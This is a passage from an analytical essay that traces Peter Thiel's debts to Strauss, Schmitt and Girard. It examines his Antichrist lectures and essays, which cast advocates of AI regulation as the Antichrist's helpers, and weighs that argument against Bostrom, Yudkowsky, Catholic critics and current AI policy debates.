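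Liberties calls this outlook Straussian, but it draws its material on Strauss from Thiel's essay. None of its many quotations from Karp and Zamiska mentions Strauss. Karp and Zamiska do write that a country must know how much leverage it has before it debates whether a policy is just. This resembles Strauss's remarks on wars for survival, but it is a common argument. Karp, who wrote his doctorate in Germany on social theory and studied briefly under the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, could have met it in many places. He also has a business reason to make it, because he sells military software.

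Karp doesn't hide much either. On an earnings call, he said that Palantir was proud of "making America more lethal". An article in Liberties nevertheless raises the possibility that the "true message" of his book is that liberalism cannot exist, although the same article warns against readers who find true messages everywhere. Its stronger, plainer criticism is that Karp and Zamiska write as if Silicon Valley refused to work for the government, when the big technology companies together hold military contracts worth tens of billions of dollars.

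Michael Anton, an essayist from the Claremont Institute's circle who has served in both Trump administrations, knows Strauss's work well and has a much better claim to be called a Straussian. In *The Stakes* (2020), he presents Caesarism as one possible future for America and describes it as one-man rule, about halfway between monarchy and tyranny. Strauss had similarly treated it as a form of rule for a people no longer able to live under a republic. Anton uses the idea to warn conservatives about how far he thinks the republic has decayed. He wrote about it in English and under his own name, so by 2020 a writer on the right did not need to hide an interest in Caesarism behind a German quotation.

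Costin Alamariu, who writes online as Bronze Age Pervert, has readers on the tech right, though he is not a technologist. His book *Selective Breeding and the Birth of Philosophy* (2023) began as a doctoral thesis at Yale. He takes from Strauss the idea that Plato's public defence of philosophy conceals a more dangerous teaching. Alamariu believes this teaching is that philosophers and tyrants both originate in aristocracies that bred people for quality, as they bred animals. His use of Strauss's method is serious in that he applies it to old books by writers who had reason to be afraid. He uses it to defend a belief in natural hierarchy that Strauss's more moderate followers would not attribute to Strauss.

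The links to Schmitt are often looser. Ganz claims in Unpopular Front that Anton and the blogger Curtis Yarvin have both cribbed Schmitt's theory of emergency dictatorship, in which someone must be able to suspend the law to save the state, but he quotes neither of them. Yarvin wants a chief executive to run the United States like a monarch, but he credits the Victorian essayist Thomas Carlyle more often than any other thinker. In the Ralph Bunche Institute's *Authoritarian Ideas, Old and New*, the historian Richard Wolin traces a line from Schmitt and Spengler to Bronze Age Pervert and to technology executives who dabble in political theology. Such a line can show that old ideas have become attractive again, but showing who has read whom requires quotations or citations.

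Most people who say "Straussian" in conversation mean only that a remark has a second meaning. Leslie retells an example from the writer Nate Silver, who once asked Thiel whether he considered himself lucky. Thiel talked for half an hour, and Leslie suspects that Thiel was hiding an admission that he believes in predestination. Leslie may be right, but a listener can notice that someone has avoided a question without knowing anything about Strauss.

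Some of the interest in Girard is just as shallow. Leslie imagines would-be billionaires ordering Girard's books, hoping to find the secret of Thiel's success. Thiel used Girard's theory more seriously. Leslie thinks Thiel invested in Facebook because he saw how strongly people's habit of copying and competing with each other would draw them to it. If so, he made a fortune from the kind of rivalry Girard warned about.

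J.D. Vance, whom Thiel introduced to Girard's ideas, wrote in a 2020 essay on becoming a Catholic that Girard had shown him how people "shift blame and our own inadequacies onto a victim", and that it was time to stop. Four years later, as a candidate for vice president, he helped to spread a false rumour that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. Leslie calls this classic scapegoating, because the Haitians, like Girard's typical victims, were poor, foreign and accused of bizarre acts. Vance said that he was willing to "create stories" to make the media notice Americans' suffering, and later explained that he had meant drawing attention to what his constituents had told him. Either way, he defended an attack on one group by pointing to the suffering of another, which Girard had warned against.

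## The Antichrist lectures and the case against AI regulation

### The San Francisco lectures

Thiel discussed the Antichrist publicly well before his lectures became news. In a 2024 interview with the Hoover Institution, he said that nuclear weapons can "rain down fire and brimstone" and that it is perhaps strange not to relate them to the Bible. He also said that the Antichrist is in some sense a type, which Nero or perhaps Napoleon had already fitted. Bradley Onishi, who has followed Thiel's talks back to 2019, told Gazetteer SF that he found "not much new" in notes from the San Francisco series.

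Thiel gave that series on four consecutive Mondays, starting September 15, 2025. The ACTS 17 Collective, a nonprofit that promotes Christianity in the technology industry, hosted it. The first lecture sold out. SFist (2025) noted that it was supposed to be off the record, but recordings soon reached journalists. Two of the fullest accounts are *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* in Reason, a libertarian magazine that found much to like, and *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.’* in The Nerd Reich, a newsletter that opposes him.

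In the first lecture, Thiel described the Antichrist of the present century as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". In the second he spoke of "the legionnaires of the Antichrist", people who "argue for world government to stop science". He named Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher of existential risk, and Greta Thunberg, the climate activist. Fortune (2026) and Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer* also quote him as saying that the Antichrist himself, not just a follower, would be "someone like" Thunberg or Yudkowsky.

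Other names on the circulating lists are doubtful. Arc includes the investor Marc Andreessen, but Reason and The Nerd Reich do not, and he would be an odd choice because he wants technology to advance faster. Thiel brought up Bill Gates but dismissed the idea that he is the Antichrist. He said he would listen to anyone who sincerely argued that Trump is the Antichrist, and a spokesman later said Thiel doesn't believe it himself.

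The third lecture was largely about money. Thiel described an "incredible machinery of tax treaties, financial surveillance, and sanctions architecture", and complained that "it's become quite difficult to hide one's money". He connected this with the mark of the beast in Revelation, without which nobody can buy or sell. He gave his audience no "systematic formula" for resisting the Antichrist and told them to make their own choices.

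### The essays and the later talks

Thiel also wrote two essays on the Antichrist with Sam Wolfe for First Things, a conservative religious magazine. One of them, *Voyages to the End of the World* (2025), starts from Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis*, the story of an island whose scientists have mastered nature. Thiel and Wolfe claim that Joabin, a wise man who befriends the visitors, is secretly the Antichrist. Part of their evidence is that the island's name means "son of peace" or "son of safety". Bacon never says that Joabin is the Antichrist, so this is a looser kind of esoteric reading.

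The essay then turns to *Watchmen*, a comic in which a billionaire fakes an alien attack, killing millions, so that frightened governments will unite. Thiel and Wolfe write that he knows "the way to secure power is to scare us about the future". They compare this with *One World or None?*, a 1946 film that called for world control of atomic energy. They think a Christian should rephrase the title's question as "Antichrist or Armageddon?" and answer "Neither". They hope for "a narrow, third way" but don't describe it.

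Thiel and Wolfe's *The Pope and the Antichrist*, published in First Things in July 2026, argues that Pope Benedict XVI believed he was living in the end times and hinted at it for decades before he said so plainly. It draws on a story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, in which the Antichrist is a gifted humanitarian who promises peace. Thiel and Wolfe suggest that Benedict suspected Hans Küng, a liberal theologian who wanted the world's religions to agree on a common ethic.

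This essay mentions AI once, in a list of dangers that worry young people, and never mentions regulation. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, wrongly tells Fortune's readers that the essay portrays AI regulators as the Antichrist's helpers. Thiel made his case against AI regulation in talks and interviews.

The essay ends by criticizing Benedict's hints. Thiel and Wolfe write that there is "a time and a place for esotericism", but not when the fate of the world is at stake. Thiel wrote something similar in 2007 about a day when no secret knowledge will be left. Yet Smiley (2026) reports in *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, for Baptist News Global, that guards took even paper notebooks from his audience in Nashville two months after the essay.

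Thiel repeated the lectures in Paris in January 2026 and in Rome in March. In May, Pope Leo XIV made AI the subject of his first encyclical. That summer, Thiel told an audience in Aspen that the pope was "working for the Chinese Communists". Walters (2026) explains in *Peter Thiel in Aspen* that Thiel meant the pope's call for AI regulation unintentionally helps them.

The Nashville lectures ran from September 28 to October 19. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) quotes recordings that Politico obtained. Thiel said that Barack Obama and the pope were using the unpopularity of AI "to boost their own popularity", and that the pope wanted to distract people from the Church's sexual abuse scandals. He also attacked effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has paid for much of the research on AI safety. He said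 that many of those who work on AI had been "brainwashed" by its ideology. According to *Thiel’s 'Antichrist' Never Turns Up* (Motycka), Thiel spoke for about six hours without saying who the Antichrist is.

### The argument and its weak points

Stripped of its fiction and prophecy, Thiel's case consists of five claims:

1. Technology could destroy civilisation.
2. Fear of this will make people demand control over technology.
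3. Such control works only if it reaches everywhere, since any country left out could build the dangerous thing.
4. A power that reached everywhere would be tyrannical, and almost impossible to remove.
5. Whoever promises safety is therefore more dangerous than the technology.

Thiel agrees with Yudkowsky and Bostrom that technology could destroy civilisation, but he disagrees with them about the remedy. According to *Peter Thiel in talk on ‘Antichrist’ says he told Elon Musk* (Dastin, 2025), he thinks a world ruler would block the inventions that could prevent Armageddon. This is possible, but the argument assumes that protective inventions will come in time if nobody slows the dangerous ones, which people who want to slow AI down doubt.

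The history in *Voyages* is poor evidence that fear leads to world government. Thiel and Wolfe cite a speech of June 1963 in which John F. Kennedy, still shaken by the Cuban missile crisis, hoped for "peace for all time". Two months later, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed by treaty to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground and under water. The treaty left each government in place and allowed any of them to withdraw.

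Thiel can draw on Bostrom for the claim that control must reach everywhere. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. One day humanity may draw a black ball, an invention that by default destroys whatever civilisation makes it. If anyone could build a nuclear bomb in a kitchen, for example, a few murderous people would be enough to destroy civilisation. Bostrom argues that surviving such a discovery would take far stronger policing and global governance, and he imagines everyone wearing a device that monitors them.

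Thiel is right that this is a drastic proposal, but his summary is unfair, because Bostrom doesn't want to stop science. Bostrom thinks giving up technology in general is neither feasible nor desirable, and prefers to delay dangerous inventions and speed up protective ones. He leaves open whether the urn holds a black ball, and he warns that the surveillance he describes would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism".

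Yudkowsky fits Thiel's description better. He wants an international agreement to halt the most advanced AI, and in 2023 he wrote in Time that countries should be willing to bomb a data centre that violates it. This treaty would be much less than a world government, but it would need to cover every country able to build such AI. Thiel knows these ideas well because he once helped fund Yudkowsky's work.

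Thiel's strongest point is that a worldwide tyranny might never end. Many people who work on AI safety agree, and the usual definition of existential risk includes a permanent dictatorship, which would ruin humanity's prospects without killing everyone. In a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that a world government would make totalitarian rule more durable, because no freer country would remain for people to compare it with. Anyone who proposes worldwide controls should therefore be able to say how people could get rid of them. But unregulated AI could also lead to tyranny if one government or company built a system powerful enough to dominate the rest.

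The argument is weakest where it moves from ordinary regulation to a one-world state. Most AI rules are national or narrower, such as a law that makes companies test their models or let outsiders audit them. Fortune (2026) points out that international accords work through national legislatures, courts and elections. Thiel could answer that limited rules will fail and that their supporters will then keep extending them. That is a fair worry about a plan to halt AI altogether, but a weak objection to a safety test, which does some good even if other countries require none. International bodies also don't always expand their reach. Inspectors have checked nuclear sites under the Non-Proliferation Treaty for half a century, yet several countries with nuclear weapons remain outside it.

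Even if a one-world state were likely, Thiel would have to show that it is a greater danger than the technology. He offers no estimate of either risk and relies instead on a verse in First Thessalonians, where destruction comes upon people just as they are saying "peace and safety". He told the New York Times that the Antichrist would take over by talking "about existential risk nonstop". This is a bad way to identify suspects, because honest people warn of danger too. The Nerd Reich's *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?* suggests that Thiel himself fits the description.

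### Replies from Yudkowsky, Catholics and Girard's followers

Yudkowsky replied to the Washington Post that, as he understood it, authorities from several denominations considered Thiel's view of AI regulation incompatible with conventional Christian belief. That should trouble a Christian, but it doesn't affect the argument about world government, which one can make without the Bible.

In Rome, the opposition came from Catholics. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan priest who has advised the Vatican on technology, called Thiel a heretic in an essay whose title asks whether he should burn at the stake. Patheos' *Peter Thiel’s Political & Theological Vision* (2026) leaves open whether the question was a joke. e-flux's *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* (2026) reports that Benanti also spoke of a "theological regime change". According to the National Catholic Reporter, Catholic universities initially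 linked to the lectures denied any official part in them.

Wolfgang Palaver (2025), through whose work Thiel discovered Schmitt, gave a more searching reply in *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires!* He was answering Thiel's earlier talks, since he first published the article in February, seven months before the San Francisco lectures. Palaver grants that Thiel sees how easily the katechon, or restrainer, can turn into the Antichrist. But he thinks Thiel still expects too much from political power, and he finds the same temptation in the 2007 essay's appeal to a Christian statesman. He adds that the restrainer also promises security, a promise Thiel treats as the mark of the Antichrist.

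Palaver thinks Girard put his hope in individuals who try to renounce violence. In a sentence missing from the English translation of one of his books, Girard credits the delay of the apocalypse "perhaps above all" to such people. Palaver would like nations to cooperate and give up some of their sovereignty without merging into one state. Thiel's choice between Antichrist and Armageddon leaves out this possibility, although Palaver says little about how such a world would deal with a country that refused to cooperate.

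Not all of Girard's readers object. First Things' *When Envy Turns Apocalyptic* finds a similarity between Thiel's warning about an "unjust peace" and Girard's fear that frightened societies would accept a counterfeit one. Both readings have support in Girard, who distrusted promises of peace as well as the empires that claim to protect people from false ones.

Thiel's friend Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir with him, defends the lectures on different grounds, arguing in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist* that old models can help people think about new problems. An article in *Reason* favors the lectures' conclusion over their theology and treats the Antichrist as a libertarian warning about crises that enlarge the state. It also reports details that fit this reading badly, including Thiel's scorn for "lame libertarian abstractions".

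### Palantir, AI investments and taxes

Thiel has invested in AI companies, and Palantir sells data analysis to governments. Lichtenberg concludes that Thiel's Antichrist is "a composite portrait of everyone who would constrain his portfolio". He accepts that Thiel may be sincere, but objects that people cannot discuss a rule on its merits once one side has linked it to the Antichrist.

The second objection is the better one. A financial interest is a reason to check an argument carefully, but it doesn't prove the argument wrong. Thiel was writing about the Antichrist long before anyone proposed to regulate chatbots. And Palantir's interests are mixed, because governments that watch their citizens more closely need more of what it sells. This is why the columnist Ross Douthat asked Thiel whether the Antichrist might use Palantir. In San Francisco, Thiel conceded that companies like PayPal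 and Palantir get "partially co-opted", but said they would never be "simply in sync with DC".

Thiel's self-interest is clearer when he talks about taxes and charity. Dastin reports that Thiel urged Elon Musk to abandon his pledge to give away most of his wealth, warning that the money would go to left-wing groups that Gates would choose. Thiel had used actuarial tables to calculate that Musk's chance of dying within a year was equivalent to giving Gates $1.4 billion. He told his audience that great fortunes could help resist the Antichrist if tax authorities didn't seize them first.

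### What changed after 2007

The Antichrist of the lectures comes from the 2007 essay, where he already unites the world by promising peace and security. The search for a course between two dangers also comes from that essay. The essay's aliens also reappear when Thiel and Wolfe quote Schmitt's line that humanity has no enemy, "at least not on this planet", to explain why the villain of *Watchmen* needs to invent one.

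Thiel's earlier support for Echelon is much harder to reconcile with the lectures. In 2007 he feared what a few people could do with technology, so he suggested worldwide surveillance by secret services. Bostrom later reasoned in much the same way, though with more warnings about the result. Thiel now counts Bostrom among the Antichrist's legionnaires, and neither Reason nor The Nerd Reich reports that Thiel mentioned his own earlier proposal. He had hoped Echelon would bring about a global *pax Americana*. Kennedy, in the speech that Thiel and Wolfe dislike, had ruled out "a Pax Americana enforced on the world by American weapons of war".

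Thiel still holds some of that hope. According to Reason, he praised the CIA of the later Cold War as "sort of this rogue thing outside the State Department". He also called America both the natural candidate for restrainer and "ground zero of the one-world state". He may therefore still trust secret power when one nation uses it against an enemy, although the financial surveillance he condemns is also largely American.

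Thiel's essay for the Cato Institute, *The Education of a Libertarian* (2009), better explains this part of the lectures. In it he opposed "confiscatory taxes", wrote that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible, and looked for "an escape from politics in all its forms" on the internet, in space or on the ocean. He recalled that PayPal had set out to create a currency beyond any government's control. Even without any theology, someone with these hopes would see a one-world state as the worst possible outcome, because it leaves nowhere to escape to.

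Yet the two essays contradict each other. In 2007 the abandonment of politics was what the Antichrist offered, and two years later Thiel was recommending something like it. The lectures combine the villain of the first essay with the goal of the second. His libertarianism has also been in question for some time, and in 2020 the magazine that later praised the lectures ran an article called *Wait, Wasn't Peter Thiel a Libertarian?*

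### The present dispute over AI policy

Thiel's position now separates him from the heads of the largest AI companies. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called on the industry to slow the pace at which its models gain new abilities, so that safety work can catch up. Tuddenham reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk backed him. Their companies would slow themselves down, which requires no world state. Thiel could reply that the plan will fail unless competitors abroad join, and that this would require the kind of global agreement he fears.

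The United Nations has come closer to what Thiel warns about. On November 23, 2026, five weeks after the last Nashville lecture, Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Al Jazeera reported the call in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. The framework would be worldwide, but governments would write it, and the UN has no police force to impose it on them.

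Some American officials reject global oversight of AI as firmly as Thiel does. In September 2025, while Thiel was lecturing in San Francisco, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". Kratsios was once Thiel's chief of staff, so Thiel could have influenced him. But Kratsios appealed to national sovereignty and technological progress, which are familiar themes in American politics, and an official could hold his position without knowing of the katechon.

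Thiel certainly influenced Vance, but the two still disagree. In his 2026 memoir, *Communion*, Vance credits Thiel as a major figure on his path into the Catholic Church. Thiel said in the lectures that he worries about Vance being "too close to the Pope".
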